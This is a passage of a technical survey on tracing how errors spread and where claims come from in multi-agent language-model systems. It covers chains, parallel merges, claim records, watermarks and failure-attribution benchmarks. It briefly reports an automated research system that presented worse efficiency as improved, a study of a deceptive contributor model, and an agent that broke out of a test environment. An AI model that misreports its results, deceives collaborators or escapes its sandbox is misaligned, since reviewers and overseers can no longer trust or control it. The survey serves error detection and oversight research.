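Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive a chain with checks. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying the shares they missed gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106,

or 10.6%, compared with a measured survival of 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and changes of format that the checks failed to match.

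A more basic problem is that multiplying the rates works only if each one describes just the errors that the earlier checks missed. If they did, at least one check would have flagged 1 − 0.106 = 89.4% of the errors, but the study reports 76.9%. The confidence intervals are also as wide as one would expect for all 346 errors, not for the 85 that got past the first check. The rates are therefore shares of all the planted errors, so multiplying them is wrong.

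The three checks largely overlapped. The first flagged about 261 errors and all three together flagged 266, so the later two added only five. About 80 errors, or 23.1%, escaped every check. This is more than the 16.2% that survived, so some errors must have disappeared without being flagged.

The 89.3% also exaggerates how well prose hides an error. By the time the third check examined the writer's text, only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in it. If a check can flag only an error that is still present, dividing each rate by the share of errors present gives a fairer comparison:

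first check: 75.4 / 96.8 = 78%

second check: 51.7 / 70.2 = 74%

third check: 10.7 / 24.6 = 43%

Errors do seem harder to detect once they are in prose, but detection falls much less steeply than the original rates suggest. These figures have the same uncertainty about errors that survived only in calculated form.

### How much damage a repeated error does

An error can remain in the final text without affecting the decision someone makes from it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured the effect on decisions by editing conversations between agents. Each agent held one fact needed for a legal, financial, medical or software decision. The agents spoke in turn and could see earlier messages. A separate model then made the decision from the transcript.

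Park and colleagues define *error uptake* as a later agent using a wrong or unsupported claim from an earlier message to write a new sentence. Rejecting or correcting the claim doesn't count. GPT-5.5 labelled the sentences that showed uptake in finished transcripts. The researchers then deleted those sentences, left the original error in place, and had the deciding model decide again.

They also measured how much agents benefit from building on each other's messages. They gave the deciding model the facts that the agents had communicated faithfully, with and without the agents' correct inferences, and excluded sentences that directly stated an answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct decisions over 158 transcripts for each model that the agents ran on.

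| Agents' model | Deciding model | Deleting error uptake | Adding correct inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | +2.5 | +14.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | +1.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | +5.7 | +17.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | +7.6 | +8.2 |

Deleting the sentences that built on an error had a statistically clear effect only for the Qwen3-235B agents. Even GPT-5.5, the stronger deciding model, did better without them. For tracing, this is further evidence that removing only the first appearance of a wrong claim may not be enough.

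The two columns are only roughly comparable. The researchers added the correct inferences to a clean list of facts, but made the deletions in the original transcripts, which still contained all their other mistakes. Deletion also shortens a transcript, and the experiment had no control for deleting a similar amount of unrelated text.

Park and colleagues did not apply the deletion test to agents that wrote simultaneously, since those agents could not see one another's errors. When a Qwen3 model made the decision, it did better with messages written in turn, while GPT-5.5 did best with messages written simultaneously, perhaps because it could draw the inferences itself and had fewer repeated errors to deal with.

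### Bad contributions to a parallel merge

When drafts are written in parallel, an error can't spread from one to another, but the synthesizer can still adopt it. In another TeamGym experiment, agents wrote simultaneously about 44 tax cases, and some agents had none of the needed facts. When those agents had irrelevant source material to write about, the team decided correctly 21.2% of the time. Deleting their messages raised this to 68.9%, with the useful messages unchanged. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the irrelevant messages did harm by their length, by distracting the deciding model or by contradicting the useful messages.

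Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how one deceptive model affects a Mixture-of-Agents system. The system they tested had two layers of three models and a final synthesizer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, the deceptive model lowered the system's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%. The synthesizer's model scored 38.1% alone, so the deception removed the entire benefit of using several models.

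The worst result was a fall in accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, in a reading test where each contributor saw only part of the passage and the synthesizer saw none of it. When contributors had the full passage and one of them merely argued for a wrong answer it had been given, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 96.4%. The second case is closer to an honest mistake in one draft, and the other drafts almost completely offset the error.

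Three such contributors did more harm, especially in the first layer. Accuracy was 66.7% when they filled that layer and 87.2% when they filled the second, where they could read correct answers from the first. This is a good reason to trace answers in a layered system beyond the drafts that the synthesizer read directly.

### Error messages that became news

A synthesizer can also produce a false claim from text that contains no claims. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in a personal assistant that had been running continuously for months. Every night, the assistant had a model read about 290 notes in separate calls and extract points of interest. A final call looked for connections among the results and sent the user a digest.

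One night, a malformed character broke the requests, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" messages. A logging function wrote these messages to the same channel as the extracted points, so the program saved them as findings. The final model call received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models). The system delivered this to the user as an ordinary digest, and none of its automated tests failed.

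The most important repair was a single change that sent the log messages to a separate channel. The wrong text in the digest looked nothing like the error messages that caused it, so fact-checking the crisis it described would have shown only that the crisis hadn't happened. Someone who opened the saved inputs would have seen the error messages immediately.

Wu reports three other fabrications among 22 incidents over about eight weeks. In one, the assistant read a list of research papers related to the user's project and announced that the project had been released. The list was accurate but wasn't labeled with its purpose. All the incidents come from one system, whose operator classified them with the help of an AI model, so the counts don't show how common such failures are. Wu estimates that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures.

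### When rewriting removes errors

Merging and rewriting can also correct mistakes. For example, AggLM produced a correct answer from eight wrong drafts. Researchers have measured such corrections in both chains and parallel systems.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Unlike the agents in the financial pipeline, each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers matched claims between consecutive answers and recorded what happened to them. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. Another 21.3% were errors it preserved, and 7.3% were errors it made worse.

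In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Part of this fall comes from the choice of models, since GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama-3-70B, which had the lowest score, always wrote third. But when Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 in last place, compared with about 0.42 in first place, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. Factual accuracy in the same chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because models also removed or changed correct details.

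Chains do not always improve a text this way. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that unsupported details accumulated over five stages even when every stage used the same model.

The best evidence about parallel merging comes from medicine. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared single models with three kinds of team, each ending in a synthesizer, and checked both the final answers and the explanations. Teams gave better answers in 23 of 36 comparisons, but the effect on hallucinations in the explanations was clear in only 12. Hallucinations decreased in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and increased in the other eight.

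The choice of synthesizer made a large difference. Jang and colleagues kept the drafts that Qwen3-32B had written for a set of medical exam questions and changed only the synthesizer, to GPT-5.4-mini. The share of claims that contradicted the references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%, and the share that no reference could confirm or refute fell from 16.7% to 11.2%. GPT-5.4-mini may have filtered out errors or written more from its own knowledge.

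One of their results resembles the change from "a fifth" to "grew strongly". When three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote answers and a fourth merged them, the share of contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that no reference could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. These are small differences from single runs, but they show why a text with fewer proven errors is not necessarily more reliable.

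Some systems remove errors by keeping only what several drafts agree on. Ghosh and colleagues used their alignment method this way on biographies. At nearly every agreement threshold, it gave one of the best available combinations of accuracy and number of correct facts. Wolf and colleagues grouped contributions by similarity and discarded the smaller group, which raised accuracy in their worst case from 44% to 82%.

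This works when mistakes are rare and differ between drafts. Jang and colleagues gave the synthesizer in one of their teams a rule that required two drafts to agree. In the clinic example, such a rule would keep 480 and discard 420, so a reviewer should check a figure that appears in only one draft even if the synthesizer left it out.

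## Recording where claims come from while the system runs

Comparing texts, removing drafts and reading attention weights all reconstruct where a claim came from after the synthesizer has written it. The system can instead record each claim's origin as it runs, so that a reviewer who doubts "rose by a fifth" can look up the figures behind the phrase. Ablation also depends on good records, because rerunning the synthesizer without draft A requires a saved copy of the rest of its input.

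### What to save

A system that merges drafts should save:

- every draft, including abandoned ones, with a label, the name of the model that wrote it and a list of the texts that model had read
- the exact input to the synthesizer, with the drafts in their original order
- the synthesizer's version and settings, such as how much randomness it used
- a claim table with each claim's source, evidence and verification status, and every later change to the claim

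A list of the texts each author had read can show that draft B is a revision of draft A. Saving the exact input matters because programs often shorten long prompts. If a length limit cut the correct figure from the end of draft C, a reviewer with only the complete drafts might wrongly think the synthesizer had seen it. Without a record of the model's version and settings, a later rerun may test a different model. Developers can't save all of this if a service encrypts the messages between agents, as OpenAI's does.

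Ordinary software can save the drafts, input and settings automatically. The claim table takes more work, because a person or a model has to split the text into claims and link them to their sources. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that this work is necessary because a log of actions doesn't show what supports a claim. In one of their examples, an automated research system called The AI Scientist was trying to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method needed 23% more computation, but accuracy rose, and the system's paper presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and the measurements but nothing that connected them to that conclusion, so independent evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

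In reply to developers who object to the overhead of claim-level records, Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking reports by hand takes more resources. They cite studies in which graph-based memory made agents cheaper or more successful, but those results are about task performance and don't show how long an audit takes.

### The record for "rose by a fifth"

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format for research papers that AI agents can process. Each claim in this format has a statement, a status, an origin, pointers to its evidence, conditions that would refute it, and a list of the claims it depends on. The same fields work for the clinic example.

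| Claim | Statement | Origin | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clinic treated 400 patients last year | Drafts A, B and C | None | Unverified, but the drafts agree |
| 2 | The clinic treated 480 patients this year | Drafts A and B | None | Unverified, conflicts with claim 3 |
| 3 | The clinic treated 420 patients this year | Draft C | None | Unverified, conflicts with claim 2 |
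| 4 | Patient numbers rose by 20% | Calculation: (480 − 400) / 400 = 0.20 | Claims 1 and 2 | Unverified, depends on a disputed figure |
| 5 | Patient numbers rose by a fifth | Rewording of claim 4 | Claim 4 | Unverified, depends on a disputed figure |

The evidence field for claim 2 would point to the sentences in drafts A and B. If draft A marked its count as provisional, that warning would stay with claim 2 even though the answer omits it. The refuting condition for claim 5 could be that the clinic's books show fewer than 470 or more than 490 patients this year, assuming last year's count of 400 is correct.

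When a reviewer checks claim 2 against the books and finds 420, a program can follow the dependencies, flag claims 4 and 5, and recalculate the rise as 5%. A program that checks figures at each handoff could enter its results in the same table.

The link from claim 4 to claim 2 is the least certain entry. If the synthesizer filled in the table itself, that link is only its own account of what it did and, like a citation, could be a post-rationalization. Having the synthesizer do arithmetic with a calculator tool and logging the numbers it enters is safer. The log would show that the calculation used 480, but not whether the synthesizer took that figure from draft A or draft B.

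Rasheed and colleagues propose several measures for such records, including three simple ratios:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source implies the claim / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all such conflicts

Suppose the clinic answer cites drafts A and B for "rose by a fifth" and doesn't mention draft C. Its coverage is 1 out of 1 and its soundness is 2 out of 2. Draft C conflicts with both A and B, but the answer reports neither conflict, so its contradiction transparency is 0 out of 2. A reviewer who checked only coverage and soundness would miss the problem.

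Claim records can also help the system write better answers. In *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents search the web and a coordinating model arranges their findings in a graph that links claims to the evidence supporting or contradicting them. The coordinator labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, sends out more agents to resolve the doubtful ones, and then writes the answer from only the question and the graph. Evidence from one web page counts once, however many agents found it, so that repetition isn't mistaken for confirmation, but two pages that copied the same report would still count twice.

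Zhang and colleagues tested the graph on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online. With identical search results, the system answered 69.3% of questions correctly when the coordinator received the findings as plain text, 72.0% when it also received the connections between them, and 74.5% with the full labels. The test did not check whether the links were correct.

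### What a log proves

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. The simplest record is a *structured log*, which lists events such as model calls and tool outputs. An *execution graph* shows which steps depended on which others, and an *evidence graph* links claims to the texts that support or contradict them. The survey also distinguishes a *static schema*, which defines the fields and links a record should have, from *runtime provenance*, the actual links in one run.

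The survey defines nine kinds of link. The table applies them to the clinic example.

| Link | Clinic example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The synthesizer received drafts A, B and C | Log |
| Generate | The synthesizer produced the answer | Log |
| Update | A corrected answer replaced the first one | Log, if the system keeps versions |
| Trigger | The conflict between 480 and 420 caused the system to start a checking agent | Log, if a fixed rule started the agent; otherwise reruns |
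| Depend on | The synthesizer would have written something else without drafts A and B | Reruns or ablation |
| Derive | "A fifth" is a transformation of 400 and 480 | Comparison of the texts, or the model's own report |
| Support | 400 and 480 together imply a rise of a fifth | A judgment by a person or model |
| Contradict | 420 and 480 can't both be correct | A judgment by a person or model |
| Invalidate | The clinic's books show 420, so nobody should rely on 480 any longer | A judgment that also considers which source has more authority |

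The most important distinction for tracing is between "use" and "depend on". In the survey's terms, "use" means only that the system supplied a text to a step. A step may receive ten texts and depend on one. The clinic log would contain the same "use" entry for all three drafts, although ablation showed that their effects differed. A reader can therefore tell from a log which texts were available to the synthesizer, but not which of them it relied on.

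A complete log is better at ruling out drafts that never reached the synthesizer or any agent whose work fed into its input.

Wang and colleagues also classify links by their origin. Software can log a link directly, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or an agent can declare it. Declared links, such as citations and the reasons in the LLM Council's saved notes, are the weakest.

More detailed logging soon stops being useful, because even a record of every token would not show which draft the synthesizer depended on. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and putting the remaining effort into making runs replayable and setting a fixed procedure for judging support.

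### Whether agents keep the records intact

Claim records are useful only if they survive each handoff. Zijia Cao and Hanqing Dou tested this in their November 2026 paper *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and passed each one through five agents. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next.

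In one condition, the agents exchanged plain text. In the other, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and returned all of these in JSON, a structured data format. The agents ran on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model throughout, and one chain used all five in a fixed order. An entailment model compared each output with the original claim and counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other.

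| Chain and format | Equivalent after the first agent | Equivalent after the fifth agent |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain text | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| One model, with records | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Five models, plain text | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| Five models, with records | 100.0% | 95.7% |

These differences are large, but the structured format may simply have encouraged copying. An agent filling in a field for the claim can easily repeat the same text, whereas an agent asked for a summary is more likely to reword it. In the one-model chains, most of the gap was already there after the first agent, before any changes could accumulate. In the five-model chain, the average change in meaning, measured by comparing embeddings, was 0.000 after each of the first three agents, as we would expect if they had copied the claim word for word.

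Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their records separately and left this for future work, so the experiment can't show whether the source, the evidence or the status had any effect. A good control would use the same JSON format with only the claim in it.

Copying is harmless when a claim only has to reach the end of a chain unchanged. But a synthesizer that turns 400 and 480 into a percentage has to merge claims into a new one, which no agent in this experiment did. The agents also didn't verify any claims, despite the wording of the instructions, so the claims had no more support at the end than at the beginning.

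The agents also sometimes lost parts of the record. Mistral, fourth in the mixed chain, returned all the required fields correctly in only 64.6% of its outputs. Granite, which came next, did so in 99.9%, but this score only compares its output with its input, so it doesn't count fields that earlier agents had already lost. A sensible precaution is to keep the fields away from the models by having each agent return only a claim's text and an identifier, which ordinary software can use to attach the rest.

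### Hiding the author's identity in the text

Records are no help once someone has pasted the text into an email and left the records behind. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting the information in the words themselves. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent a secret key that leaves a statistical mark, or *watermark*, in its text:

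1. Before an agent's model picks a token, a program slightly raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others. The agent's key and the preceding token determine which ones.
2. An auditor who has all the keys later calculates how strongly each key would have favoured each token in the text.
3. The auditor averages these scores over stretches of 64 tokens, because a single token is very weak evidence.
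4. A change in the scores marks a boundary between agents. The auditor assigns each stretch between boundaries to the agent whose key fits it best.

Adding the mark requires control over token probabilities, so a developer who receives only finished text from a commercial service can't do it.

Nian and colleagues joined the outputs of four to six agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, into one text and removed the labels. Their method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent, compared with at most 32% for GPT-5-mini, which used the text alone. The method's marks did not detectably reduce accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems, though a test of that size could miss a small loss.

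A second experiment used transcripts of failed multi-agent runs in which annotators had identified the agent responsible for the failure. Nian and colleagues either removed the agents' names from the transcripts or joined all the messages and split the text at random points. A model then tried to identify the responsible agent using one of three search methods. The table shows its success rate, in percent.

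| Search method | Original transcript | Names removed | Names removed, with marks | Boundaries scrambled | Boundaries scrambled, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 35.3 |

The scores near zero are unsurprising, since the model has almost no way to name the right agent from a transcript without names. The marks restored roughly half of the ability lost relative to complete transcripts. They were less useful for finding the step at which the run went wrong, raising accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points when names were removed.

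The "final text" in these experiments was a series of messages by different agents, not a synthesized answer. Nian and colleagues also tested texts after shortening them, translating them into another language and back, or replacing parts with unmarked text. Translation into Chinese and back, the change most like rewriting by another model, lowered token accuracy by about 5%. But translation keeps the content in the same order, and in that test the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended. Nian and colleagues did not test a synthesizer that merges several drafts, and they acknowledge that heavier rewriting weakens the marks.

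The marks will probably fail there because they consist of small biases toward certain tokens, and the synthesizer chooses every token of its answer. If it writes "rose by a fifth", the phrase carries the synthesizer's mark, even if the figure came from draft A. An auditor could tell that the synthesizer wrote the phrase, but not which draft the figure came from. Draft A's mark would survive mainly in long passages that the synthesizer had copied.

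Some of a source's watermark can still carry over into a new text based on it. In *Ward*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) used this to detect whether an AI search system was using someone's documents without permission. They rewrote the documents with a watermarking model, asked the system questions about them, and checked its answers for traces of the watermark. Their watermark favours a random quarter of the vocabulary at each step, so about 25% of the tokens in unmarked text are favoured ones. By their formula, a single 400-token answer would need almost 34% favoured tokens to count as marked, while 100 such answers taken together would need less than 26%.

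Pooling many answers could therefore show that a synthesizer regularly draws on a certain agent's drafts, but not which draft one short phrase came from. The synthesizer's own watermark would make detection even harder. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that when watermarked text passes through another watermarking model, the marks can interfere, and a stronger one can make a weaker one harder to detect.

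### Protecting the records from changes

An outside reviewer also has to trust that nobody has edited the records. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signatures or other protection against tampering in the system descriptions they reviewed. Without such protection, whoever runs the agents could change, shorten or reorder the logs. This doesn't matter much for debugging, where the same people produce and read the logs, but it is a serious weakness in an audit. Some systems may have protections that their papers don't mention, and the survey covers a selected set of works.

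One remedy is for the system to deposit a cryptographic hash of each draft with an outside party. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file, so the reviewer can later detect a change from 480 to 420 in draft A. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting only the structure of a log (its entries, links and order) might be enough to reveal deletions and reordering without exposing private contents. However, this would not reveal a changed figure inside a draft.

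Protecting a record against tampering doesn't make it correct. An unaltered log of the clinic system would still contain the wrong figure of 480, along with any mistaken judgments about which draft supports which claim. Tamper protection can also conflict with privacy, because the clinic may have to delete patients' details from its saved drafts, and the remaining text would no longer match the deposited hash.

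## Deciding whether a trace is good enough for oversight

Tracing takes effort, so a team needs to know whether it helps a reviewer catch errors. The case for using traces in oversight rests on four premises:

1. The trace names the drafts that influenced a doubtful claim.
2. It leaves out few of the drafts that mattered.
3. The flaw is easier to see in those drafts than in the final answer.
4. The reviewer gets the trace while there is still time to act on it.

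In the clinic example, all four premises hold if the trace leads from "rose by a fifth" to the 480 in drafts A and B, and the reviewer checks that figure before the summary goes out. Because all four must hold, if each held for 80% of the flawed claims that met the earlier ones, the trace would lead to a correction for only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of all flawed claims.

### Finding the source of a failure

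The largest body of evidence on finding the right source comes from research on *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run from its log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the task and Who&When, a set of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method it tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

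Methods from 2026 do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which follows an error from step to step and then has a model judge which correction would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for steps that relied on earlier ones and checks whether each used the earlier steps properly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete inputs and systems that a method can rerun. The 2026 benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error.

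| Method and test | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the paper that introduced Who&When | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA, Who&When, hand-built systems | Natural | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE, Who&When, hand-built systems | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| EMFA, Who&When, automatically built systems | Natural | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, Who&When, automatically built systems | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
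| Best method with reruns, TraceElephant | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| BLADE, Who&When Pro, Magentic-One runs | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |

EMFA and BLADE are practically tied at finding the step in hand-built systems, since they differ by only one log out of 58. The TraceElephant result comes from tests in which the method also received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 27.6%.

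Better models may explain much of the progress. The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks it to find the faulty step. On the automatically built systems, this method scored 15.9% in Liao and colleagues' comparison and 50.0% in Guo and colleagues' comparison. Guo and colleagues used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. On logs from the same agent system, Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 31.0% of the natural failures (the hand-built Who&When logs) and 80.9% of the planted ones (the last row of the table). Length probably accounts for part of this gap, since some of the hand-built logs have more than 100 steps, while runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5.

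Planting an error can also leave clues unrelated to the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, as a side effect of how the error was planted, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without using the content of the run. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost only 4.2 points.

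These results only moderately support the premise that a trace can identify the right source. For naturally occurring failures, the best methods identify the right agent about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. None of these tests measured which drafts influenced a particular claim.

### One decisive error or every draft that contributed

In Who&When, an error is *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failed run into a successful one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change. If several errors qualify, the right answer is the earliest:

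decisive step = the smallest *i* for which correcting step *i* makes the run succeed.

Naming the earliest decisive step helps a developer who wants one place to start, but it can leave out every draft that contributed. Suppose all three clinic drafts gave the same wrong figure, 480. If only one were corrected, the synthesizer would probably still write "a fifth", so no draft would be decisive. The earliest decisive step would be the synthesizer's, although it faithfully used what it received.

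*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction can fix. It selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In the clinic variant, the three drafts would probably tie.

Failed runs often contain several errors. *AgentRx* (2026), a benchmark of failed agent runs, found at least two failures in 68% of its Magentic-One runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore defines the task as predicting a set of steps. There may even be no faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions and can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

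Merged drafts are especially difficult to trace. The method in *AgentEval* (2026) named the wrong root cause 28% of the time, and 41% of those mistakes involved independent failures that met at a single step, as happens when a synthesizer receives two bad drafts.

Even experts often disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently annotated 289 logs, and their choices differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The researchers argue that benchmarks with one correct answer mark reasonable attributions as wrong and so underrate the models. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views.

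The rules for assigning blame matter too. When a checker misses an error it was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues blame the checker rather than the agent that made the error. By that rule, a synthesizer told to resolve conflicts would be responsible for "rose by a fifth". That might be fair, but a reviewer looking for the figure to correct still needs to find drafts A and B.

### What a trace can leave out

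A trace can miss a draft when the records are incomplete. Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that this omission made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 failures. In their own tests, hiding the inputs and the description of the system lowered step accuracy from 30% to 17%. This is another reason to save the synthesizer's exact input.

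The method can also miss drafts. Leave-one-out gives low scores to drafts that repeat each other, and a model reading a long log may stop looking once it finds a plausible cause. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* by giving the judging model three more turns. In each, they instructed it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. They tested this on 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.471 to 0.608. Merely asking the model to reconsider raised the score to 0.479.

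For GPT-5.5, however, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the advantage of asking for new evidence depends on the model. On short logs, the extra turns often made a model abandon a correct answer. A sensible rule is to ask for another search only when unread material remains.

Finding the exact location of an error remains difficult even with the extra turns. In 33 failed research runs, the better of the two models found the earliest harmful passage in eight (24.2%). *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) looks for every error in a run, using patterns of how one type of error tends to lead to another. This helped most models detect error types, but in the main comparison, the best score for getting both the type and the location right was 15.3% on general research tasks and 2.0% on programming tasks.

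No existing benchmark shows how complete a trace is. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole provenance chain, from evidence and tool calls through memory to safety and recovery. They note that *trace completeness*, the share of actual events and links that a trace contains, still has no agreed definition. It is hard to measure because nobody knows what a trace left out. They suggest building a reference system that logs everything and scoring other traces against it.

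It is also hard to measure whether the links are correct, because a run can have several defensible sets of links. If draft A already supplies 480, one annotator may count draft B as a dependency and another may not. One solution Wang and colleagues propose is to score each link separately and give more weight to links that more annotators marked. They also recommend reporting how often the annotators agree, because their level of agreement limits the score any method can achieve.

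### Seeing the flaw and acting on it

The premise that flaws are easier to see in the drafts has good support for changed figures. Both of Singh and Pawar's detectors caught fewer errors after agents had calculated with the figures and rewritten them. But sometimes the source is correct and the next agent makes the mistake. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.

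A reviewer who followed the trace to the program's output would find nothing wrong there, so for each handoff, the trace has to show both the source passage and what the next model wrote from it. If the clinic's synthesizer had misread draft C's 5% as a fifth, a reviewer comparing the two would see the mistake.

There is less evidence about whether reviewers can act in time. *CatchBench* (2026) classifies Who&When Pro as a test of diagnosis after a run. Diagnosis at that point is early enough for a report that a person reviews before publication, but too late if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

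Long records also take time to read. Raj and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and accessed systems at Hugging Face. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed. Automated reading can be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that running BLADE on all 1,228 failures in their experiments cost about $1.90. But a person must still check the findings, and Who&When and its successors score automated methods rather than the people who use them. Little is therefore known about how many more errors a reviewer would catch in time with a trace.

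### Objections to relying on traces

Even a trace that names every relevant draft can't reveal an error that all the drafts share. If A, B and C all wrongly gave 480, a reviewer might take the agreement shown in the trace as confirmation, although drafts by the same model often share mistakes. The reviewer can still check the figure that the trace recovers, but a system that sends only disagreements to a reviewer would never flag it.

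Some claims don't come from any draft, because the synthesizer learned them in training or worked them out itself. If the tracing method can return "no draft" for these claims, the reviewer knows to look for an outside source. A method that always returns the top-ranked draft will name one that didn't supply the claim, which could be worse than having no trace.

A more basic objection is that a correct draft and a wrong one can influence an answer equally, so a list of influential drafts shows a reviewer where to look but not what is wrong. Guo and colleagues' experiments support this objection. Telling the judging model which steps depended on which others had mixed effects on its accuracy. Adding findings about whether each step had used its source properly raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets of failures they examined. This modest gain suggests that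 a trace works better when it includes a check that each source supports the step that used it.

Reviewers may also trust a neat diagram too much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation" when attribution is weak. Hou and colleagues warn against treating their method's output as a definitive diagnosis. Showing the uncertainty would help, for example with a note that the claim appeared in 16 of 20 runs with draft A and in 12 of 20 without it. A team has to test whether reviewers would pay enough attention to such a note.

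### An acceptance test

Since no benchmark covers draft tracing from end to end, a team should test the methods on its own synthesizer. It can plant known errors and measure how often each method finds them:

1. Choose at least 100 past questions with saved drafts. For each one, pick a fact that all the drafts state correctly and that the team can check.
2. Choose a believable wrong value. Have the original models rewrite the drafts, some with the wrong value and the rest with the correct one. Change every heading, table and calculation that depends on the value.
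3. Prepare the versions in the table below, varying which drafts contain the error and the order of the drafts.
4. Run the synthesizer several times on each version, with its usual instructions.
5. Mark the claims in the answers that depend on the wrong value. Count the answers in which the error disappeared separately.
6. Give each tracing method the marked claims and the access it would normally have, but no information about where the errors are. Record every draft it names.

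| Version | Drafts to name | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error in A | A | The method favours the majority |
| Error in A and B | A and B | The method misses drafts that repeat each other |
| Error in A, B and C | A, B and C | The method treats agreement as confirmation |
| Fact removed from every draft | None, if the answer still states it | The method always names a draft |
| No error | A, B and C, with no warning | The method raises false alarms |

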